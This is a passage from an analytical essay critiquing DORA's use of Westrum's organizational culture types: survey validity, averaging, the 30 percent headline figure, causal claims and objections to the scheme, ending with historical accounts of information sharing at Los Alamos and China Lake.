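The new wording is mostly an improvement. The old statement about messengers combined two claims, so people whose colleagues learned from failures but blamed whoever reported them could not answer accurately. "Failure causes inquiry" came from Westrum, but an employee might take "inquiry" to mean a disciplinary hearing. The replacement is clearer, though probably easier to agree with. The engineers at Thiokol and Marshall could have said honestly that they treated each damaged O-ring as an opportunity to improve the joint, even while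 the shuttle kept flying.

DORA made a bigger change by using only the generative column. Westrum's generative organizations train messengers, but DORA asks only whether messengers are punished. Bureaucratic organizations don't punish them either, so the engineer with the screwdriver, in the calm workplace, could have answered 7. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Someone who disagrees that new ideas are welcome may have a boss who rejects them or a procedure that delays them for a year. The six answers show roughly how generative a workplace seems to the person answering, but not which of the other two types it resembles.

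DORA also left out the first row of the table, which describes whether an organization is oriented to power, rules or performance. In Westrum's theory, the leaders' preoccupations produce the rest of the culture, but none of the survey statements mentions leaders. Most of the statements concern the respondent's own team, so the furniture crew whose warning about the varnish got no further than the purchasing department would probably get a high score.

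### Reliability and validity

Forsgren and Humble call the result a latent construct, something researchers can't observe directly and must infer from several related answers. Forsgren points out that you can ask people for the temperature of a room, but they have no such number for culture. If you ask only one question and people misunderstand it, you may never find out, whereas with five you can drop one that gives odd results and still have four.

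The researchers write statements based on the theory, put them on cards and ask 20 or 30 people to sort the cards by theme. If the piles match the intended themes, the statements go into the survey. After collecting the answers, the researchers check three properties of them.

- *Reliability* is consistency. People who agree with one statement about culture should tend to agree with the others.
- *Convergent validity* means that statements meant to measure the same thing correlate strongly with what they have in common.
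- *Discriminant validity* means that these statements correlate less with statements meant to measure something else.

In 2014, one of the planned scales failed a check of this kind. Forsgren had written five statements on how teams find out about failures and expected them to form one group, but they formed two. One group was about alerts from a team's own monitoring, and the other was about reports from outside the team, such as from customers. Only the first group predicted performance, which an average of all five statements would have hidden.

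DORA claims high validity and reliability for the six culture statements but gives no figures in its guide. The 2016 talk and the slides give none either, though *Accelerate* has a chapter on how these properties are tested and two statistical appendices.

Even a good reliability figure would not show that each person rates the six statements similarly. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is 6*r* / (1 + 5*r*) for six statements whose answers have an average correlation of *r*. If *r* is only 0.3, alpha is 1.8 / 2.5, or 0.72, which is above the 0.7 that researchers commonly accept. But at a correlation of 0.3, one answer accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in another. A scale can therefore pass the test even if many people who mostly answer 6 also answer 2 to one of the statements.

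Discriminant validity is the most doubtful of the three. In 2016 the researchers wrote new statements based on Google's Project Aristotle, which ranked psychological safety first, and checked which other statements they grouped with. Half of them, apparently those on psychological safety and dependability, grouped with the Westrum statements. The other half, on the meaning of the work, grouped with statements about identifying with one's employer. Forsgren and Humble took this as support for Google's findings and dropped the new statements as unnecessary.

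This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether survey respondents distinguish psychological safety from generative culture, and it suggests that they mostly don't. However, it is only a brief remark in a talk, with no numbers given.

Forsgren also argues that a latent construct is hard to manipulate, because a liar would have to lie consistently on every statement, and so would everyone else on the team. That is a fair answer to the worry about lying, but it doesn't address the effect of mood. Somebody who is fed up with work may mark down all six statements without meaning to deceive, and the answers will still be consistent.

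### What an average hides

DORA advises users to average the six answers into one score. The imaginary person in the table answered 5, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 6, which average 4.5, slightly above neutral. Somebody at an unremarkable workplace who answered 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 and 5 would get the same score. The person in the table, however, works on a team that shares its work and welcomes ideas but punishes people who bring bad news. Their most important answer is the 2 that shows this punishment, and the average hides it.

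Averaging the six answers makes sense for research on thousands of people, where oddities in single answers tend to cancel out, but a manager who wants to know what is wrong with one team should read them separately. Averaging across people can also hide a problem. If nine members of a team give the messenger statement a 6 and one gives it a 1, the team still scores 5.5, but that one person may be the only member who has ever had to report a serious fault.

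It is also unclear what score would make a team generative. Forsgren and Humble told their audience that about a third of their respondents worked in pathological cultures, about 55 percent in bureaucratic ones and about 20 percent in generative ones, but they didn't explain which scores separated the three types. These were loose spoken estimates, and they add up to more than 100 percent. DORA's guide gives no cut-offs either.

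Later figures are hard to reconcile with those shares. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) converts every score to a scale from 0 to 10. The average for Westrum's culture was 7.3, and only a quarter of respondents scored below 6.1. The neutral point on this scale should be 5, which would mean that at least three-quarters of respondents agreed on balance that their workplace was generative. Cultures may have improved in seven years, or different people may have answered. If a third of workplaces were still pathological, some of the people in them must have given them favorable scores.

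Fear could produce such answers, because workers who expect to be punished for bad news have good reason not to tell their boss so in a survey. Forsgren and colleagues warn about this, noting that managers in pathological and bureaucratic cultures use measurement as a form of control. They quote the management thinker W. Edwards Deming: "whenever there is fear, you get the wrong numbers". Forsgren knew of several teams that used the six statements every three months as a quick check. An anonymous survey by outsiders has less of this problem than one run by the employer, so the scale probably works worst as a tool for managers in the organizations that most need it.

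### The surveys of 2014 to 2017

*Accelerate* covers four yearly surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organizations. Forsgren and colleagues measured software delivery performance in four ways: how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases changes, how quickly it restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes cause problems. They measured organizational performance by asking respondents to rate their employer's relative profitability, market share and productivity.

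In DORA's surveys, generative culture predicted job satisfaction as well as software delivery and organizational performance. IT Revolution gives the direction of these relationships but not their size. The best-known figure from the surveys is that high performers were twice as likely as low performers to exceed their organization's goals. That figure compares teams that deliver software well with teams that deliver it badly, so it doesn't measure the effect of culture.

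The surveys also suggested that culture depends on working practices. Teams scored as more generative if they kept their software ready to release at any time or managed their work by lean methods from car manufacturing. The researchers concluded that "you can act your way to a better culture". This partly contradicts Westrum's view that culture comes from what leaders care about.

In a chapter of *Accelerate*, the consultants Steve Bell and Karen Whitley Bell describe what this looked like at the Dutch bank ING. Each team met every day in front of a wall chart of its work and problems. If a team couldn't solve a problem, its lead took it to a meeting of leads, and sometimes to the next level up. The problem stayed on the wall until somebody solved it, and the answer was passed back down through the same meetings. When senior leaders demanded that teams become twice as effective, Jannes Smit,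 the manager, told the teams, "If the quality isn't there, don't release. I'll cover your back."

So the routine carried bad news upward, and Smit made it safe to act on. The Bells had helped train ING's managers, so they were not neutral observers. The story supports both theories, because Smit, a leader, introduced the practices.

### The 30 percent figure of 2023

Nearly 3,000 people answered the 2023 survey. DORA examined seven aspects of culture, and only Westrum's was associated with a "substantial increase" in all four kinds of performance. The table compares it with three of the others. Operational performance is how reliably a service works for its users.

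| Aspect of culture | Team performance | Organizational performance | Software delivery | Operational performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westrum's culture | Substantial increase | Substantial increase | Substantial increase | Substantial increase |
| Focus on users | Substantial increase | Substantial increase | Minor increase | Substantial increase |
| Knowledge sharing | Minor increase | Minor decrease | Substantial increase | Substantial increase |
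| Job security | Minor increase | No effect | Minor increase | Minor increase |

A skeptic could say that if a higher score improves every outcome, the score probably measures how much people like their jobs. The rest of the table shows that job security had little or no effect, which is some evidence against this, because people who like their jobs would presumably also feel secure in them.

The row on knowledge sharing fits Westrum's theory less well. DORA defines knowledge sharing as how ideas and information spread across an organization, which is closer to Westrum's information flow than most of the six statements are. Yet it was associated with slightly lower organizational performance. If DORA held the Westrum score constant in this estimate, the result may reflect only what knowledge sharing adds beyond that score. The report is also inconsistent about knowledge sharing, which according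 to a later page does not help software delivery.

DORA's headline finding was that teams with generative cultures have 30 percent higher organizational performance than teams without them. An appendix explains how DORA calculates such percentages, using an invented example about sunshine and happiness.

1. DORA fits an equation to the answers. In the example, happiness = 5.64 + 0.19 × sunshine + 0.14 × temperature.
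2. It picks a high and a low value of sunshine, one standard deviation above and below the average. (The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread.) Here these are 7.7 and 4.9.
3. It sets the temperature at its average, 0.24, in both cases, so that only sunshine differs.
4. The equation then predicts a happiness of about 7.1 with a lot of sunshine and 6.6 with little.
5. Dividing 7.1 by 6.6 gives 1.08, which DORA rounds to 1.1 and reports as 10 percent higher.

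DORA doesn't work through the calculation for culture, but its averages allow a rough reconstruction. Respondents rated their organizations' performance at 6.3 out of 10 on average. If the high and low predictions are equally far from that average, a 30 percent gap means about 7.1 against 5.5. This difference of 1.6 points is fairly large, about half the distance between the top and bottom quarters of respondents. But it reflects respondents' opinions of their organizations' performance, so it doesn't mean 30 percent more profit.

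The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If DORA had kept the answers on a scale from 1 to 7, those two predictions would be about 5.3 and 4.3, and the headline figure would be 23 percent.

"Teams without" generative cultures are not necessarily pathological or bureaucratic, either. Judging by the spread of the scores, a team one standard deviation below the average scored about 5.4 out of 10, just above neutral. The comparison is therefore between teams whose members strongly agree with the six statements and teams whose members have no strong view, and it reveals little about places where people are afraid.

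### Who benefits, and what AI does

DORA found that generative culture was generally associated with much less burnout, but with more burnout among the 15 percent of respondents who identified as underrepresented because of race, gender or another characteristic. The same was true of good documentation and stable teams. DORA had expected none of this and says that it needs more research.

One possible explanation is unequal work. Underrepresented respondents reported doing more repetitive work, and DORA wonders whether they also do more of the writing that good documentation requires. A generative culture needs similar work, since somebody has to run the reviews after failures and keep in touch with other departments, often without much credit. However, formal rules for sharing work fairly didn't reduce burnout in this group. DORA doesn't report the size of the culture effect, and any estimate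 would be based on only about 450 people. Still, the finding shows that something can help the average employee while harming a minority, and a company that looked only at the average would miss the harm.

More recently DORA has concentrated on AI tools. In 2023 it found that they slightly improved individuals' well-being but had no effect, or perhaps a harmful one, on team performance. DORA (2024) found that 39 percent of respondents had little or no trust in AI. It also found that inspiring leadership was associated with better team performance, which is closer to Westrum's view of where culture comes from. In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90 percent used AI at work, according to Digital Watch's *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report*.

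*State of DevOps 2025*, a review by the software company Splunk, summarizes the main claim of the 2025 research: AI amplifies the culture a team already has, speeding up strong teams and worsening the dysfunction in struggling ones. This is plausible, because a team that ignores warnings about bad code will soon ignore three times as many if a tool lets its developers write code three times as fast.

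To test whether AI amplifies good cultures and harms struggling teams, researchers would need an equation such as performance = *a* + *b* × culture + *c* × AI + *d* × culture × AI. If AI amplifies good cultures, *d* is positive. If it also harms struggling teams, *c* + *d* × culture is negative when the culture score is low. Splunk's term "engineering culture" is broader than Westrum's concept of culture, so the finding would support his types only if researchers measured culture with the six statements.

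### What "predicts" means

DORA asked each person about both culture and results in a single survey, rather than measuring a company's culture and then tracking its later performance. Culture therefore "predicts" performance only in the sense that people who gave their culture a high score also tended to report good performance.

Forsgren and colleagues list six kinds of analysis and place their own in the first three. The third, which they call "inferential predictive", means testing a hypothesis from an established theory without an experiment. Forecasting and establishing causes come higher on the list, and they write that they lacked the data for either. However, they also say that readers can interpret the arrows in their diagrams as "drives", "affects" or "impacts". One endorsement at the front of their book praises it for proving "a causal link".

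Forsgren tests for prediction only if a study follows the same people over time, assigns them at random or starts from a theory. Otherwise she reports a correlation. Her surveys meet only the theory condition. She said in 2016 that she had no data over time, and that no company would agree to spend less on technology for her experiment, so she could not assign them at random.

Starting from a theory keeps researchers from searching through hundreds of correlations and believing whichever one turns up, but it doesn't show whether culture raises profits or profits improve culture. For example, a software company might win a huge customer and have so much money that managers relax and nobody minds much when a release goes wrong. Its staff would then report a generative culture and excellent profits, though the profits came first.

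The theory also had less evidence than the researchers believed. Humble told the audience that Westrum had found he could predict safety outcomes from information flow, but Westrum's evidence was mostly accident stories and a few small studies.

Another weakness is that both ratings come from the same person, as they did in the survey of intensive-care staff. DORA's defense is that Forsgren checked whether this had distorted the answers and whether late responders differed from early ones, but she lists these checks without giving their results. The problem is probably smaller for software delivery, since "how often do you release?" has a factual answer that a good mood won't change much. It is worse for organizational performance, where people give their impression of how their employer compares with its competitors.

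The link between team culture and organizational performance is also hard to explain at large companies. More than a fifth of the 2023 respondents worked for organizations with at least 10,000 employees, where one team's culture can hardly affect profits. If ratings of team culture and organizational performance still correlate there, either the team's culture resembles the whole company's, or people who like their team also think well of their employer.

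The sample is another common worry. In the early years, the researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media, especially people who knew about DevOps, and asked them to pass the survey on. Readers of earlier reports would have known which answers a good team was supposed to give. For 2023, DORA also used a survey panel to reach groups it had been missing, and it compared its sample with a survey of over 70,000 developers. It chose statistical controls by drawing diagrams of what might cause what. These changes are improvements, although the controls cover only what the researchers thought to ask about.

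The software developer Martin Fowler raised several of these points in his foreword to *Accelerate*. He had been frustrated that the yearly reports gave results without the reasoning, which he felt "greatly undermined their credibility". He was glad to have the methods in print, but he noted that the surveys still captured "subjective perceptions" and wondered how well the sample represented the industry. He was also wary of confirmation bias, because the conclusions matched what he had been recommending for years, and he wanted other teams to confirm those conclusions by different methods.

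DORA answers doubts about relying on a single survey by noting that it has found the same pattern year after year. The pattern is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of one sample. But if happy employees overrate both their culture and their company, they will do it every year, so repeating the survey can't remove that kind of error.

A company with good records could run a better test. In January, it could have an outsider survey its teams on the six statements and keep the answers anonymous. Over the next six months, it could use its computer logs to track each team's failed releases and repair times. The logs don't depend on anyone's mood, and culture would be measured before performance. DORA couldn't do this with its own surveys in 2016, because Forsgren did not link a person's answers from one year to the next.

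## Objections to the three-type scheme

At least six objections apply to Westrum's scheme, though some of the critics were writing about safety research in general. How much each objection matters depends on what people use the scheme for. It has to be more precise to explain why an organization lost a piece of news than to help people find where news gets lost, which a fairly crude diagnostic tool can do.

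### Three kinds or one scale

Westrum calls his three cultures types, which suggests that they differ in kind. But he also compares bureaucratic culture to the center of a normal distribution, which implies a scale on which "bureaucratic" is only a name for the middle.

Researchers could test whether organizations fall into three types by counting how many show each combination of traits in Westrum's table. The table has seven rows with three possible entries each, which allows 2,187 combinations, and only three of them are pure types. If most organizations were close to a pure type, the three-type scheme would fit. If many were half bureaucratic and half generative, a scale would fit better. If the rows varied independently, neither would fit. DORA's surveys can't settle this, because their questions cover only the generative column.

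Researchers who worked with the oil and gas industry treated the scheme as a scale and added two levels. Hudson writes in *Safety Management and Safety Culture* that they developed the five-level version in cooperation with Westrum.

| Level | Typical attitude | Westrum's type |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Safety doesn't matter unless somebody catches us | Pathological |
| Reactive | We do a lot after each accident | None |
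| Calculative | We have systems for managing every hazard | Bureaucratic |
| Proactive | We look for the problems that remain | None |
| Generative | Safety is part of how we do everything | Generative |

Hudson's levels mostly measure how seriously a company takes safety, which isn't quite what Westrum set out to classify. A tyrannical owner who fears accidents could run a company that is pathological in Westrum's sense and calculative in Hudson's.

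Hudson also claims that companies climb the levels in order and can't skip the calculative level, because a proactive company needs the systems built there. His main example is Shell, whose safety measures did develop roughly in this order, but one company's history doesn't show that others must do the same. *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity* (Hudson, Parker and Lawrie, 2006) tested what employees made of the levels, which can show whether people recognize them but not whether companies climb them in order.

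A Canadian survey shows how one organization can be at several levels. For *Assessment of Safety Culture Maturity in a Hospital Setting* (2010), Law, Zimmerman and colleagues asked staff at Hamilton Health Sciences in Ontario about ten aspects of safety culture. For each aspect, staff chose one of five statements, each matching a level. On sharing information, the statements ranged from teams that keep secrets from their own members to teams that share with organizations abroad. The survey had 163 respondents, and the researchers rated each aspect at the highest level that at least 66 percent of answers met or exceeded.

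Three aspects, including teamwork, scored as proactive, six as bureaucratic and one, personnel management, as reactive. The recording of incidents missed the proactive level by 0.16 percentage points, so one more favorable answer would have moved it up. If the levels were separate kinds of organization, you would expect the aspects to agree more closely and their levels to depend less on a single answer.

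Westrum could reply that his types are ideal types. Kamenka (1989), in *Bureaucracy*, uses the term for a model that deliberately accentuates certain features so that people can recognize them in messier real cases. No organization has to match an ideal type exactly. But then the type can't explain much. Saying that a company ignored a warning because it is bureaucratic mostly means that it tends to ignore warnings. The scheme is still useful as a diagnostic, just as it is useful for doctors to divide blood pressure into normal and high although there is no natural gap between the two.

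### Loaded labels, and rules that help

Few people will call their own employer pathological. "Bureaucratic" is less insulting but more confusing. Fenton, in *Westrum's Organizational Cultures Are Vital but Misunderstood*, recalls working in finance, where people wore suits and followed procedures carefully because they were looking after others' life savings. He thought this kind of bureaucracy suited the job, and it has nothing to do with neglecting messengers, as Westrum's bureaucratic organizations do. He suggests renaming the types "aggressive", "fixed" and "growth". These names might reduce the confusion, but few managers would describe their organization as aggressive either.

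Westrum's table contrasts "rule oriented" with "performance oriented", as if people had to choose between following rules and doing the job well. Renaming the types doesn't fix this deeper problem. Adler and Borys (1996) argue in *Two Types of Bureaucracy* that the kind of rules matters as well as the number. Coercive rules force reluctant people to comply. Enabling rules record what people have learned about the work and help others do it. With an enabling procedure, workers can fix problems themselves, know the reason for each step, see how their job fits into the whole and depart from the procedure when the work requires it.

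At one company with an international quality certificate, engineers wrote the procedures and made workers sign them like contracts. The workers thought the managers were protecting themselves from blame, and they secretly worked around the procedures. At NUMMI, a car plant in California that used Toyota's methods, workers timed their own jobs and wrote very detailed procedures with their supervisors. If someone departed from a procedure, the plant took this as a sign that the person needed training or the procedure needed changing. Workers who made a suggestion could find out how managers would judge it and what stage it had reached. The furniture crew whose complaint about the varnish ended up in a clerk's files also had many procedures, but they were unlike those at NUMMI.

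Adler and Borys sort organizations by both the number of rules and their kind.

| | Enabling rules | Coercive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Few rules | Organic | Autocratic |
| Many rules | Enabling bureaucracy | Mechanistic |

Westrum's types fit roughly into three of these boxes. The generative type is usually organic, the bureaucratic type is mechanistic, and the pathological type is often autocratic, though it may also have many rules. His scheme has no obvious place for an enabling bureaucracy.

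Aircraft carriers are also hard to place. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations at sea in a 1987 article, which Hudson cites. Carriers have strict ranks and many procedures, but when aircraft are taking off and landing quickly, people defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop operations without asking a superior. Hudson treats this loosening of hierarchy as a sign that generative organizations are essentially anti-bureaucratic. But the crew can probably improvise safely because it has practiced the procedures so often, so a carrier would be at least as good an example of an enabling bureaucracy.

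Westrum can accept most of this, because he distinguishes bureaucratic culture from bureaucracies. Someone using his table to diagnose an organization should ask whether a person who reports a fault can find out where the report is and who will decide on it, rather than count the organization's rules.

The scheme is weaker as an explanation, because if some organizations with many rules pass on bad news well, an emphasis on rules can't be the whole reason others don't. Adler and Borys cite a review of studies in which manufacturers and other businesses with more formal procedures tended to innovate more. This counts against Westrum's entry for bureaucratic organizations, "novelty leads to problems". However, most of the research they discuss is about whether rules leave employees satisfied or alienated, and it doesn't show that an enabling bureaucracy catches more faults.

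### Several cultures in one organization

The Ontario survey combined the answers from four hospital programs, and Law and colleagues warn that the programs and professions may have differed considerably. Nurses returned 63 percent of the questionnaires and doctors 2.5 percent, or about four people, so the results are weak evidence of how doctors saw the hospital.

Rank can affect how people classify their organization as much as department does. *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2013) cites a study of how fairly hospital staff thought their organizations treated people after errors. Doctors gave the most favorable ratings and nurses the least favorable, with nonclinical staff in between. A surgeon and a nurse who work in the same room could honestly assign their hospital to different Westrum types.

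Groups can also form a culture opposed to the official one. Walker (2010), in *A safety counterculture challenge to a "safety climate"*, studied a small group of workmen in the grain industry who did this.

Westrum recognizes that a unit can differ in type from the organization around it. He worries that a generative unit may become a "Cinderella" in a hostile organization, and says this happened to a naval laboratory he studied. Conversely, he says, a pathological hospital unit can get away with terrible performance if it has political connections, wins grants or publishes a lot.

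Applying the types to units rather than whole organizations works for Edmondson's nursing units, but many of the failures in the accident reports happened between units, and nobody could have found them by examining each unit alone. It is more useful to follow one kind of bad news by asking the people most likely to notice a certain fault what they did the last time they saw it, who heard about it and what those people did next. This makes the scheme a more precise diagnostic. It also makes "the company was bureaucratic" a poor explanation for any one lost message, since the next message may have taken a different route.

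### Power and conflicting interests

Talk of safety culture spread quickly as a way to explain accidents. Silbey, in *Talking about safety and culture*, counts more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade. She and other social scientists worry that such talk hides conflicts between the people involved.

A shared mission doesn't fully explain whether an organization acts on a report. Suppose a nurse reports that her ward makes drug errors because it has too few staff. She and her managers agree that patients come first, and nobody punishes her, but more staff would cost money and the managers have promised to cut costs. Whether her report leads to anything depends on who controls the budget and what they would lose by acting.

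Dekker and Nyce argue that safety researchers have mostly neglected power, or treated it as a possession that managers can hand out. Those who see it as a possession would end silence by teaching junior staff to speak up, as many hospitals do. But a trainee surgeon who has taken the course still needs letters of recommendation from the senior surgeons. Reporting can also be a way to exert power. A nurse who wants a doctor to act may threaten to report him through the hospital's error-reporting system. If she files the report, someone counting reports would take it as a sign of openness.

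Some critics name Westrum's 1993 chapter as an example of work that ranks organizations by how close they are to a cultural ideal. They argue that organizations seeking a higher rank may do whatever makes them look better, and that consultants can always add another level to sell. Hudson describes a similar problem with injury figures at one company, where a considerable part of the fall in lost-time injuries came from giving injured people restricted duties instead of time off.

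In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) finds that people who discuss safety treat culture as a set of attitudes that cause behavior, as something managers can engineer, or as something that emerges unpredictably from what people do. She argues that the first two views fail. Westrum relies on both, since in his account leaders' preoccupations shape what staff do, and a new leader can change the culture. Silbey adds, in a passage that Dekker and Nyce quote, that people who talk about culture often end up holding low-level workers responsible for what the organization did.

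That last complaint applies better to people who survey teams than to Westrum, who looks for causes at the top. Westrum treats power as a problem only in the pathological type, which he defines by it, but his critics find it in all three. In a generative organization the leader still decides what the mission is, and by Westrum's own account people who don't share the leader's priorities get passed over. Adler and Borys see a similar limit to enabling rules, which they think an organization can't have when its employees' goals diverge from its own. They want employees to have a voice, so that a lack of conflict doesn't just mean people have given in.

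The power differences that critics see everywhere can't by themselves explain why researchers learned of ten times as many errors in one of Edmondson's nursing units as in another, since doctors presumably outranked nurses in both. Differences between the nurse managers seem to have mattered too.

This objection seriously weakens the scheme as an explanation, because leaders' preoccupations may themselves be effects of budgets, owners or competitors, as the Columbia board argued about NASA. The scheme can still be used as a diagnostic and needs only one more question for each row, about who stands to lose if the news gets through.

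### Calling a company pathological because it failed

If Columbia had landed safely, Linda Ham's question about whether anyone had a formal requirement for pictures would look like ordinary good management, and nobody would quote it as an example of bureaucratic culture.

Westrum knew how most of his cases had ended before he classified them. This invites circular reasoning, in which people call a company pathological because it failed and then explain the failure by its pathology. Dekker and Nyce call a similar move "ontological alchemy". They object to the claim that any failure means somebody missed something, because it turns a judgment made afterward into a fact about the organization. Vaughan also warns against this habit in her account of Challenger.

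An observer can fill in all seven rows of the scheme for an organization that has never had an accident, so the scheme itself isn't circular. The circularity comes from how people use it, and researchers could design a test that avoids this problem.

The researchers would have to choose the organizations before anything went wrong, and include many where nothing ever would. Observers who know nothing about the safety records would fill in the table from particular events, such as what happened to the last five people who reported a fault. The observers would need a written rule about whether to code actions or motives, as the Columbia case showed. The researchers would then wait and count something that doesn't depend on what staff choose to report, such as deaths.

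The hard part is waiting for enough accidents to compare the types, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose 2 percent of bureaucratic organizations and 1 percent of generative ones have a serious accident each year. If researchers follow 50 of each for five years, they should expect about five accidents among the bureaucratic organizations and two or three among the generative ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 500 of each, they would expect about 50 and 25, which would be fairly convincing.

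Cultures may also change during the wait. Aubrey Daniels' *Understanding Organisational Safety Culture*, an article from a consultancy, mentions a 2014 study in which safety climate surveys predicted severe incidents for only about three months. If that is typical, researchers would need to repeat their observations several times a year.

Bisbey (2019), in *Safety Culture*, finds the link between safety culture and safety outcomes "largely inconsistent". This finding is about safety culture in general, but it means that nobody should assume a proper test of Westrum's types would support them. Until somebody runs one, the claim that an organization's culture caused a particular accident is at best a reasonable guess.

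Circularity hardly affects the scheme's use for diagnosis, because a company that fills in the table before anything has gone wrong isn't explaining a failure. It may learn, for example, that nobody in one workshop has reported a fault since the foreman humiliated the last person who did.

### When the mission is in dispute

Passing information to whoever needs it for the mission works well until somebody has doubts about the mission itself.

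Suppose a company is building a dam. One engineer finds a crack in the foundation, and by evening the person who can stop the concrete pour knows about it. Another engineer learns that far more people live in the valley than the planners thought, and she doubts that the company should flood it at all. If the mission is to build a good dam, her colleagues don't need this information to do their jobs. They may listen kindly and then ask her to stop distracting the team.

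In a generative organization, people who care a great deal about a project can take doubts about it personally, so an employee who has doubts about a dam may find that her most committed colleagues are the worst listeners, even if nobody bullies her. She might do better at a bureaucratic company that has a procedure for objections, because the clerk who handles them doesn't care whether she supports the project.

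Westrum could answer that generative organizations encourage people to speak up and think unconventionally, and that the company has defined its mission too narrowly. If the mission were to improve life in the region, it would include the people in the valley, and the company would have a reason to listen to her news. This is a fair answer, but it means that whoever words the mission also decides which bad news counts. In Westrum's account, that person is usually the leader, who may have the most to lose if the project stops.

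Of the six objections, this is the most serious for the diagnostic, because a company could get the best entry in all seven rows and still be unable to hear that it is doing the wrong thing. Anyone using the table should therefore also ask what happened to the last person who argued for stopping a project. The objection doesn't affect Westrum's explanation of how news about cracks travels.

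## Open discussion inside secret institutions: Los Alamos, China Lake and the intelligence agencies

An institution can protect its secrets with an outer perimeter, which separates its people from everyone else, or with inner compartments, which separate its people from one another. Most secretive institutions use both. The cipher-locked room where Perkin-Elmer worked on Hubble's mirror was an inner compartment that kept out the company's own quality inspectors. An outer perimeter doesn't stop people inside it from taking bad news to a colleague, so a secretive company might have good information flow if it relied on the perimeter and had few compartments.

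### Los Alamos

Both policies operated in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, wanted its scientists to talk freely.

Groves had reasonable grounds for compartmentalization. A spy can pass on only what he knows, so a spy in a small compartment can do only limited damage. Groves also believed that people who knew less about the rest of the project would stick to their own work. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. He therefore had little reason to arrange everything for the convenience of one laboratory.

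Oppenheimer argued that because nobody had designed such a weapon before, nobody could predict which physicist would need which fact. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he offered Groves tight controls on what left the laboratory in return for free communication inside it. But Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in April 1943 because he thought Groves's policy would cut the laboratory off from the rest of the project. *Here's your damned organization chart*, a chapter on the laboratory's early days, quotes him telling Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back."

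The rules that resulted were a compromise.

| Information | Rule |
|---|---|
| Conversation among cleared staff | Unregulated, though the laboratory urged people to think before speaking |
| Secret documents | Open to anyone who could work better, or keep secrets more easily, by reading them |
| The weekly colloquium on the laboratory's work | Open to scientific staff but not to technicians |
| Engineering details at other sites, and production schedules | Groves forbade discussion, though Los Alamos needed the information |
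| Personal letters | Censors read them from December 1943 |

The colloquium was the main point of dispute. Groves complained that people there discussed too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to exclude the technicians. Ben Diven, a physicist who attended, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that hundreds of people could come and that Oppenheimer insisted they be able to discuss everything. Given Groves's ban, "everything" probably meant everything about the laboratory's own work.

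Outside the laboratory the controls were severe. Until the fall of 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies, and Army security men watched the nearby towns. Richard Feynman, then a physicist in his twenties, discovered that a censor had removed a shopping list from one of his wife's letters, believing it to be a code. Inside the laboratory, Feynman could call Hans Bethe, the head of his division, crazy. Feynman says in *Los Alamos From Below* that Bethe wanted somebody to argue with and made him a group leader for it, which is a clear case of rewarding a messenger.

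The benefits of this openness are harder to show. Before he moved to Los Alamos, Feynman went to Chicago to learn about the bomb by asking each research group to explain a problem to him. One group had been working on its problem for three months and solved it in half an hour after he suggested a different method. This is Feynman's own account and may be embellished. Commentators call the colloquium a master stroke, while Diana Hollis, the head of the laboratory's classification office, credits the project's success to "a true classification culture" in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023). Neither claim can be tested, because nobody can rerun the project without the colloquium or without the classification culture.

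There is better evidence of the harm compartments did. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium for the bomb, the Army told workers very little. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* notes that Los Alamos sent Feynman there to help with safety. A blog post, Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, retells how workers were wheeling around glass containers of a green uranium solution. They didn't know that enriched uranium can start a chain reaction in a much smaller quantity when dissolved in water than when dry. Officials told Feynman not to explain the danger. On his superiors' advice, he answered that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless he did, and the officials let him teach the staff.

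The workers could not have asked for this information because they didn't know it existed. Whoever decided what they needed to know had apparently left out the physics of a danger that could kill them.

The compromise at Los Alamos may have made such a gap harder to notice. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that because scientists inside the laboratory could talk so freely, Groves had to wall it off completely from the other sites. The laboratory as a whole was thus a compartment within the Manhattan Project.

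### The spies

Secrets from Los Alamos reached the Soviet Union while the laboratory's scientists were discussing their work openly with one another. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, gave Soviet agents detailed information about the design of the bomb. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, gave them data on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing it with explosives. Neither knew the other was spying. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) reports that historians have since confirmed Oscar Seborer as the fourth known wartime spy there.

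Groves's rule might not have stopped them. Fuchs and Hall both worked on implosion, so they would have known the most valuable secret anyway, though Fuchs might have learned less about the rest of the bomb. The other known spy, David Greenglass, was a machinist and so was not allowed into the colloquium. All three had passed the security checks. The more compartmentalized parts of the project had trouble too. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) counts over 1,500 investigations into unauthorized disclosures across the whole program.

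The spies at Los Alamos count against its openness, but less than their number suggests, because the main failure was in vetting. Still, when vetting fails, an institution whose members talk freely with one another can lose more secrets.

### China Lake

Westrum's favorite example of a generative organization was also secret. At China Lake, a naval weapons laboratory in the Mojave Desert, a small team developed the Sidewinder missile in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Westrum calls the laboratory "a prime example of a generative system". He describes himself as "kind of a peacenik" when he read a newspaper article about the missile, and he read it only because a student kept insisting. The article led him to write a book about China Lake.

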